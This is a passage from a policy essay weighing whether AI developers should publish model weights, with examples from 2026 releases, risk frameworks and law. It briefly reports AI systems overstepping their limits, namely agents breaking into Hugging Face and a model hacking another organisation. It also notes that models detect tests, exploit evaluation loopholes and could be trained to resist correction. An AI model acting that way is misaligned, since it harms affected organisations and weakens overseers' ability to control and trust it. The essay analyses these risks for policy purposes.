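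Bostrom tentatively thinks that openness about code and science increases existential risk on balance, by making the race between developers closer. Openness also has some long-run benefits. It makes it harder for a small group to seize control of the future, and it lets outsiders examine a project's safety. Outsiders may be especially useful there because developers get clearer feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe.

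His conclusion depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI sooner. But anyone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about whether humanity survives the transition.

The argument applies only partly to weights. A rival that downloads a model does not get the method for making it, so the rival learns less than it would from published research. But it can still fine-tune the model or train its own system on the model's outputs, which narrows the gap.

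Bostrom also distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thinks developers should share safety techniques freely, provided this does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals and governance. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. A developer can therefore be open about much of its work while keeping its weights private.

Bostrom considers a policy of starting open and closing later, when the dangers grow. This would secure the early benefits, but if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the most valuable systems.

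### Getting the benefits without a release

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers look for other ways to provide what people want from openness. They acknowledge that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

| Aim | Alternatives to publishing weights | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Approved auditors, teams that try to break the model, rewards for reporting faults | A developer may choose friendly auditors |
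| New uses | Add-ons that someone reviews before publication; downloads for customers whose identity and plans the developer has checked | Approved customers may leak the files |
| Safety research | Special interfaces that let researchers fine-tune and study a model | The developer's permissions shape what researchers can study |
| Wider control over AI | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards, regulation, redistribution of profits | These require developers or governments to give the public real power |

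Some of these methods have a short track record. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits to people who reported safety problems with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but the submissions revealed little that its own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide which researchers get access, to prevent favouritism.

Supporters of withholding also favour staged release, partly because it shows developers what would happen if they published the weights. If a developer has to keep adding safeguards as more people use its model, it has good reason not to publish, since anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards.

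People can sometimes benefit from a model without running it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery system that could also design poisons. One trusted operator could run it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. They also argue that publishing weights does little to give the public a say in how companies and governments manage AI.

These are good answers to the claim that only open weights can spread the benefits of AI, but they are much less convincing on the worry about control, because none of them gives ordinary users a copy of the model that nobody can take away.

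### Mythos Preview and the warning about GLM-5.3

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all keep the weights of their strongest models private. Anthropic did not let the public use even a hosted version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage company systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. In April, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access, under the name Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in their software. The company's risk policy did not require it to restrict access in this way.

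In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compares the decision to restrict Mythos with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a model that turned out to be harmless. He argues that the fear in 2019 was vague, whereas a general release of Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card the means to attack essentially all the world's software. Willison also found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

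Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. The company invited about 150 more organisations to join and predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, while a small group of defenders received the less restricted Mythos 5.

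The quick change suggests that Anthropic had been too pessimistic about its safeguards. Publishing the weights could still have been unsafe, because Anthropic could release Fable 5 only by adding protections that people who downloaded them could remove.

OpenAI took similar steps that summer. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and strengthened protection of its weights. Three days later, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it announced two levels of special access for approved defenders.

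On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in *The Defender's Window* that companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities only a few months behind the frontier. He expected the next one, due at the end of the month, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified it from his link as Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The warning is a short passage in an essay about computer security. Brockman urged companies to repair their systems quickly and did not ask Z.AI to withhold the weights.

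Z.AI's own tests partly support him. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the open model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. It trailed on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Still, that was more than double its predecessor's 24.4%, and Z.AI achieved the gain through fine-tuning alone.

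The article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack in the 41 tasks of a British and American test. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. This is useful evidence about Kimi K3 but weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on ExploitBench. Its developer, Z.AI, took the risk seriously enough to give selected security partners access first. Z.AI also admitted that it could not control how people used the model after publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

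### Theft and accidents

Private weights can leak, as those of the first Llama did. Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks because weight files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights are about six times that size but still fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Theft of a model's weights can do less harm than publication. A government that steals them has good reason to keep them from rivals and criminals, so far fewer people get them. But if a thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as a release. A developer that withholds weights for safety therefore has to protect them well.

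Models can also do harm while their weights are private. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Brockman, suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

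These incidents are strong evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. But they do not support publishing the weights, because if developers do not know what their models can do, they cannot tell what they would be releasing.

### What one developer can achieve

Bostrom's own work contains a serious objection to withholding. He writes that if a technology allowed any small group to cause mass destruction, extra caution by one actor "would do basically nothing" to remove the danger. Other developers would eventually make the same technology, and some of them might publish it.

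One developer's restraint may still give others time to prepare. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should arrive before the dangers they protect against. Project Glasswing followed this approach by giving defenders a head start. Anthropic forecast that it would last 6 to 12 months, so its value depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws people repair in that time and on what other developers do.

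### Whether a lasting restriction would require surveillance

Bostrom believes that general protection against technologies of mass destruction would require governments to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. To illustrate, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He says the disadvantages are serious but mostly doesn't discuss them. A government with this power could make itself impossible to remove, which would be a different kind of existential risk.

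Withholding weights requires much less surveillance at first, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and a government needs to watch only those companies. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. Publishing dangerous weights could lead to more surveillance, since the police would have to worry about what people were running on private computers.

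This advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but that an equally capable model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. If costs keep falling, a permanent restriction would require governments to watch more organisations, and eventually individuals. The case for delaying release is therefore much stronger than the case for banning it permanently. Seger and colleagues accept this, writing that some models may become safe to release once society is better able to cope with them.

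### Who profits from withholding

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when customers consider open models dangerous. In his essay, Brockman recommends OpenAI's coding agent and its programme for approved defenders, although he adds that competitors offer similar tools. Anthropic used its update on Project Glasswing to promote Claude Security, a product that checks code for flaws.

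Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview for two months, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. But calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Neither company gave up anything by keeping the weights private, because selling access to closed models was already its business.

The general argument does not depend on these companies. Bostrom, and Seger and colleagues, made it years before Mythos, while working mainly at universities and policy institutes that had no models to sell. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt a company's claims about how dangerous a particular model is than to doubt the general argument, especially when outsiders cannot check those claims by examining the weights.

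## The case for deciding model by model

The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied in August 2026 on a broad index of AI ability maintained by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but they differ sharply in hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. A rule that covered every model above some level of general ability would treat the two alike.

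Supporters of deciding model by model want each frontier model tested for dangerous abilities, with the results determining whether the developer publishes the weights. They think neither openness nor closure should be the default, and they hope to replace an argument about principle with evidence. How far testing can do that depends on what the tests can detect and who decides what counts as passing.

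### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei set out a version of this view in a statement Anthropic published three days after the open letter. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei has two main fears and thinks a ban would address neither. The greater is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. That government could do this without publishing any weights, by training its most dangerous model in secret and giving it only to the army. The second is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He accepts that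 open weights may carry more of this second risk, but thinks that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asks for three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
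- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Only the third measure concerns release directly, but the other two would also affect which models people can download. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and Amodei says chip controls would hamper the training of models that are not subject to American law. His programme would probably leave fewer strong open-weight models available, though he is not asking for a ban.

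Amodei welcomes industry testing proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. He thought there was nearly a consensus in favor of testing, but within about two weeks the White House had settled on a voluntary review that exempts open models.

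Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to answer such questions. Testing a model before release can show whether it gives useful help with a virus, but not how fast governments would produce a vaccine. Somebody still has to set the standard for release by deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper software.

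### Four things to weigh

Tse and colleagues attempt to set out what that standard should take into account in a framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. It covers only models whose abilities relevant to serious risks are at or near the frontier. The framework uses two kinds of boundary from an earlier document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger protection. Tse and colleagues judge how close an open-weight model comes to these lines by considering four dimensions together.

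Deployment environment means where and under what conditions people run the model. The developer of a closed model can apply the same filters and rules to every user, but an open-weight model may run in a bank, a hospital or a private home, under the laws of any country.

The threat source is who or what could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues include human error and faults in the model itself, but focus mainly on people. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tricks that others have published; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams that can fully retrain a model; and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's.

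Enabling capability is what the model can do towards a particular harm once its safeguards are removed. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, without which the harm could not happen. If an attacker can already find software flaws but cannot exploit them, exploitation is the ability to test. An assessor can examine a closed model's system as customers will use it, but for open weights, Tse and colleagues want the assessor to estimate the most that a well-resourced downloader could get out of the model through fine-tuning.

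Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Screening DNA orders and repairing software faster both increase it. Open weights can also increase it by giving defenders tools they control.

A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the first three exceeds what society's resilience can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years.

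### Why the bar is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Suppose a closed model could guide a novice through most of a cyberattack, but its developer blocks nearly all such requests and closes the accounts of people who persist. The developer might reasonably keep offering it. If the developer published its weights, these barriers would disappear and more people could attempt the attack. Even a somewhat weaker model might be too dangerous to publish, since a professional team could fine-tune it to the same level.

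An assessor who follows this advice must not count the same danger twice. If the tests already include determined fine-tuning, the score reflects what fine-tuning can add, and only the loss of filters and monitoring justifies lowering the threshold further. Tse and colleagues give no numbers for either adjustment. They recommend "a holistic judgment" of all four dimensions and suggest thresholds could rise again if outside researchers prove good at finding and fixing problems.

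They want developers to attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it for harm and editing its weights, to learn the worst that others could do with it. They also want developers to measure the model's marginal risk by comparing it with existing tools. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified check.

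### Green, yellow and red

The results place a model in one of three zones, each with its own release decision.

| Zone | What the tests indicate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures in place | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers and auditors, approve each download, or offer the model only as a service while considering whether to publish |
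| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

For most models near the frontier, the hard decisions will fall in the yellow zone. Many of that zone's protective measures work only while the developer controls access, so publishing the weights removes the reason for calling the risk tolerable. A yellow model should therefore move to full release only if something has changed, not just because time has passed. The developer may have found safeguards that survive fine-tuning or removed the dangerous ability altogether, or defenders may have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. Tse and colleagues do not say how much improvement a developer would have to show.

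One possible solution is for developers to build a model whose dangerous abilities sit in separate modules, then leave those modules out of the published files. Amodei mentions recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this separation only at small scale.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

Z.AI had already faced such a decision in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that on 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3, gave selected partners access, and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Z.AI's list of releases, *New Released*, dates the model to 18 August, by which time it seems to have been more widely available through Z.AI's services. The partners therefore appear to have had exclusive access for about four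 days. The list gives no date for the weights, but they followed in late August, apparently about two weeks after the announcement, and are now public on Hugging Face.

The reason for caution was the model's hacking ability. Z.AI's documentation compares it with GLM-5.2, its predecessor, and with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
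| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.AI's model card lists the same figures for the rival model under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", the name of the public model with safeguards. If any of those figures came from that version, the table understates what Mythos 5 can do.

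Z.AI wrote of the gains in exploitation, "Capability is growing fastest exactly where we are furthest behind." The company had trained the model to find flaws and was surprised that it began to plan complete attacks. Z.AI also worked with Chinese security teams to use its models on real software, and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. It rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity, and the oldest was about 40 years old.

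### What two weeks could and could not do

The delay gave Z.AI time to train the model to refuse more harmful requests and its partners time to look for problems. It also gave defenders a short head start on attackers who would use the weights. Two weeks is very little time to fix flaws, since someone has to report each one, write a patch and persuade users to install it.

Most of the protections Z.AI described would not last beyond the delay anyway. It had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but these controls apply only on Z.AI's own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore calls Z.AI's guardrails temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require registration for their most capable hacking models. Hugging Face later counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month,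 although one person can account for many downloads.

Testing before release is most useful if a bad result can stop the release. Before Z.AI had finished its assessments, it announced when it expected to publish the weights. SemiAnalysis quotes the launch post as promising them "soon in two weeks", in a sentence that included no conditions. Z.AI may have been willing to change its mind, but outsiders can't know, because it never said what result would have made it withhold the weights.

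Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Z.AI's decision to do so is a real change in practice, and it shows that a company can stage a release without losing its place in the market. It is weaker evidence that the decision was right. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good staging, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, and their source is the company's own post. They do not say which zone the model belonged in.

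### Meta and the thresholds for Muse Spark Open

Meta also seems to have decided model by model in 2026. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes how the company makes such decisions. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where an AI system escapes effective human direction. Staff imagine how each catastrophe could happen, then test whether the model would "substantially contribute" to it, usually starting with a version without safeguards. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to rate the model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Staff then add protections and assess the remaining risk. One of the two executives can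 then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further protection.

Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards apply whether a model is open, closed or available through a controlled interface, but Tse and colleagues want a stricter limit for open weights. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Meta also says that it designs its tests around how it plans to release a model. A single limit on risk can still produce a stricter limit on capability for open models, provided the assessors fully account for fine-tuning and the loss of monitoring.

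Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and announced on 15 October that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The company published detailed results on the model card that day but said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, released earlier, documents the evidence behind the launch of the original, closed Muse Spark. A reader who finds a mistake in a report on a closed model can still persuade the company to restrict access. A report on an open-weight model is most useful before the weights are published, but outsiders did not have the full report on Muse Spark Open by then.

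### What the law requires

Z.AI and Meta could set their own tests because few laws govern the publication of weights. The European Union's AI Act, which goes furthest, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their work for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Licences that require large companies to negotiate separate terms may not qualify.

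The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that the exemption stops at frontier models. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. Someone who modifies a model enough to change its abilities or risks significantly can become responsible for it as a provider.

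The Act does not make a developer wait for permission to release a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a US bill, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December. Prior approval matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a regulator cannot recall open weights even a day after they are published.

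In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer instead propose an antitrust "safe harbor" for laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and impossible to plan around.

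The proposal combines a duty to release with a test for each model. Because the duty would rest on an agreement, its supporters would not have to explain why a company that never promised anything owes the public its weights. A laboratory could refuse the agreement, and one that accepted would have to stay silent or wait if its model failed. The release schedule creates a risk, because evaluators would face pressure to pass a model that customers were expecting. Letting the largest companies coordinate could also increase the concentration that the proposal is meant to reduce, although competition from the released models might offset this.

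### No agreed standard

All of these proposals need a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. Tse and colleagues write that there are no risk thresholds specific to open weights yet, and they expect organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model because their tolerance for risk varies. Amodei does not say which models are "sufficiently capable" to need testing.

This is a serious weakness when several developers have similar models. If four decide against publishing and a fifth publishes, everyone gets access to the ability, and the most tolerant developer has in effect chosen for the others. Shared thresholds would help, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI has urgently called for them. But a threshold would only reflect a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and people who disagree about open weights in general will often disagree about where to set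 it.

Judging each release separately can also obscure the total risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even when every release looks acceptable. If each of 20 releases independently carried a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. Comparing each model with what is already available makes this accumulation easier to miss, because every release raises the baseline for judging the next. Tse and colleagues sensibly ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but no single developer is responsible for the total.

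### Developers as their own judges

Z.AI and Meta each decided whether their own model was safe to publish. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process and approves releases. Even a company that judges honestly may find it hard to conclude that months of work should stay unpublished. A company that sells closed models has the opposite incentive, because it gains if strict tests stop its open competitors.

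Independent testing is the obvious remedy and already happens on a small scale. The British and American institutes that examined Kimi K3 had no model to sell. Their findings could inform a release decision, but the institutes had no power to make one. A body running Amodei's mandatory tests or the Manhattan Institute's evaluations would need the expertise to understand frontier models and the independence to fail them.

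### Changes after the test

A test examines a model as it is, perhaps with some attempt to anticipate how others will modify it. Z.AI's models show how hard those modifications are to anticipate. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. By mid-August, it had more than tripled the number of attack tasks the model could complete in two hours, through fine-tuning alone.

Few downloaders could have repeated this work, which needed Z.AI's expertise and large collections of training tasks. But Tse and colleagues tell assessors to consider well-resourced organisations. A test of GLM-5.2 as Z.AI released it would have missed most of the hacking ability that its weights could support two months later.

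Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training methods, tools or form of release change. This works well for a developer preparing its next model, but once weights are public, a new test can warn defenders but cannot reverse the release. Tse and colleagues add that tests are becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A cautious assessor should therefore leave a wide margin below any threshold, which will sometimes keep a harmless model private.

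### Who can afford the tests

Thorough testing costs money. Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 on 1,507 CyberGym tasks and 869 ExploitGym tasks, with up to six hours for each ExploitGym task, and these tests covered only hacking. A developer also needs specialists in biology, security and machine learning to test whether its model can be turned into a weapon. Google and Meta can pay for all this more easily than a public consortium or a young company.

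Exempting weaker models, as both Amodei and Tse and colleagues suggest, protects most start-ups and universities, but not a small organisation that reaches the frontier, the kind of developer that people worried about concentrated power most want to see. Governments could solve much of this problem by paying for the tests or running them. They would have to work quickly, because a delay harms an open developer more if its competitors can sell access to untested models in the meantime.

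### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that the risk is greater when a model's weights are published than when the same model is offered as a closed service. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they borrow do include loss of control, and they ask developers to disclose how they monitor a model's hidden reasoning for signs of deception. But they do not explain how publishing weights might change the danger.

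Their view has some merit. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that keeping weights private does not keep a system under control, and open weights help researchers study why models misbehave. But nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, and anyone with the files can train it to stop accepting correction or run it without supervision.

The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because until recently few open models could act on their own long enough to reveal the problem. Meta tests for loss of control and reported in April that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose that danger. Amodei wants alignment tests for every sufficiently capable model. Longtermists have particular reason to support such tests, since an AI system that humanity could never bring back under control might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended harm.

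## How many independent developers remain, and what keeps them releasing

If developers have a duty to publish weights because few others can supply them, the strength of that duty depends on how many others can. By early December 2026, six developers near the frontier, five of them Chinese, had published the weights of a large model or promised to do so within weeks. Three American companies and one French company were some way behind.

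### The count in late 2026

The leading open-weight models changed several times that autumn. On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In early December the Chinese company MiniMax launched M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax plans to publish the weights once internal and outside safety evaluations are complete, which it hopes will take weeks (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026).

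The strongest American open-weight model is Meta's Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places it slightly above GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

| Developer | Country | What it publishes | Near the frontier? | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Investors, with state help | New investment |
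| Z.AI | China | Weights of GLM-5.3 | Yes | Investors, with state help | New investment |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Weights, with a restrictive licence on the largest model | Yes | Its other businesses, with state help | The parent company's cloud strategy |
| DeepSeek | China | Weights, mostly under a permissive licence | Yes | Investors including Tencent, with state help | New investment |
| MiniMax | China | Weights of earlier models; M4 promised | Yes | Investors | Chips from Huawei and Alibaba |
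| Meta | United States | Weights of Muse Spark Open, but not of its best model | Yes | Advertising | Its executives' strategy |
| Nvidia | United States | Weights of its Nemotron models | Borderline | Chip sales | Customers that include closed developers |
| Reflection AI | United States | Beam, its first model, announced in October | Borderline | Investors | New investment |
| Mistral | France | Weights of earlier models; those of Large 4 were not out by mid-October | Borderline | Investors | New investment |
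| Thinking Machines | United States | Weights of Inkling | Borderline | Investors, and customers who pay to adapt models | An unproven business |
| Ai2 | United States | Weights, data and code | No | A foundation, the US government and Nvidia | The foundation's priorities |
| Marin | United States | Weights, data and code | No | Research funding | Access to computing power |

The "borderline" labels are a judgement. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. On that evidence, Nvidia and Thinking Machines can train large models but do not yet compete with the leading Chinese developers.

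The table may also leave out some developers. Franzen lists a model from the phone maker Xiaomi among those that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. More companies could therefore publish models, though not every company that trains one will.

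### What counts as independent

A developer is independent if it can train a near-frontier model itself and no rival, supplier or government controls what it releases. Six companies can train such a model, but how many of them are independent depends on which kinds of control count.

The six companies count as six independent developers if the concern is corporate monopoly, since they have different owners and compete hard, but as only two if the concern is government control, because China has authority over five of them and the United States over the sixth. China also helps fund several of the five. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI as beneficiaries of state support, through sources such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund.

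Chip suppliers also have some power over developers. MiniMax describes a persistent shortage of compute, and designed M4 to run on several kinds of chip, including those from Huawei and T-Head. T-Head belongs to Alibaba, so MiniMax relies partly on a competitor's hardware. Being able to switch between chips makes MiniMax less vulnerable to any one supplier, but it still needs suppliers willing to sell it enough chips.

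In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Tencent is also a rival, since it trains its own models. Its investment does not necessarily give it a say over DeepSeek's releases, but investors on that scale will eventually want a return, and giving weights away makes that return harder to earn.

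Distillation could be another source of dependence. If Chinese developers made most of their progress by training on the outputs of American closed models, they would fall behind whenever American companies managed to block them. Lambert thinks distillation helps only "a bit" and has become harder to do well, because much of a modern model's skill comes from practice environments that outsiders never see. If Lambert is right, Chinese developers depend fairly little on American models for distillation.

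Meta comes closest to full independence because it funds its models from advertising revenue and doesn't need outside investors. But it has less need than a start-up to win attention by giving models away, and it keeps its best model private.

A stricter count would include only fully open developers, which release their training data and code as well as the weights. The two in the table, Ai2 and Marin, are far from the frontier, so no one publishes everything a newcomer would need to repeat a near-frontier training run. Ai2 had come closer than most until several of its leaders left in 2026.

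### Ai2 and the cost of full openness

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, in Seattle in 2014. It is a nonprofit with about 200 staff, best known for Olmo, a family of fully open language models.

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was stepping down after more than two and a half years. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was leaving too. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest AI models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. He said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

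Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, Lebrecht and two senior researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo, and Krishna had led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text. They joined a Microsoft group that is building advanced models, partly so that the company will rely less on OpenAI.

Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. Most of its money now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual projects that Ai2 would propose. They expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over new open-source foundation models, which put future versions of Olmo in doubt. The foundation's spokesperson replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged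 and that the foundation was still developing its strategy.

Ai2 still had money. Hilf said everything it planned for 2026 was fully funded. It also kept its part in a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) are funding the project at about $30 million a year, which can support a good deal of research but would not pay for one frontier training run.

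Nathan Lambert, who has written about open models throughout this dispute, worked on Olmo and left Ai2 in mid-2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he recalls that he never got another big project going after Olmo 3, although colleagues did good work that spring. He had in mind a project on post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. He thought fully open methods for this stage were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and still losing ground. He has a reason to stress the gap because he wants to build such models himself, but he also knows the work first-hand.

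Ai2 has continued to publish. On 30 November 2026 it began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a set of five language models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Ai2 released copies of the models saved throughout training, along with code, logs and test results. It described the other releases as agents for research and web browsing and a model with new spatial abilities.

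Small models can be very useful to science. Researchers can't use Kimi K3 to study when an ability first appears in training, because Moonshot published only the finished weights. Ai2 says outsiders have used its open work to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. But a hospital or company that needs a strong model can't use Olmicro. Ai2 still supplies knowledge that might help new developers start, but the capable models come from other developers.

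### Meta's changes of course

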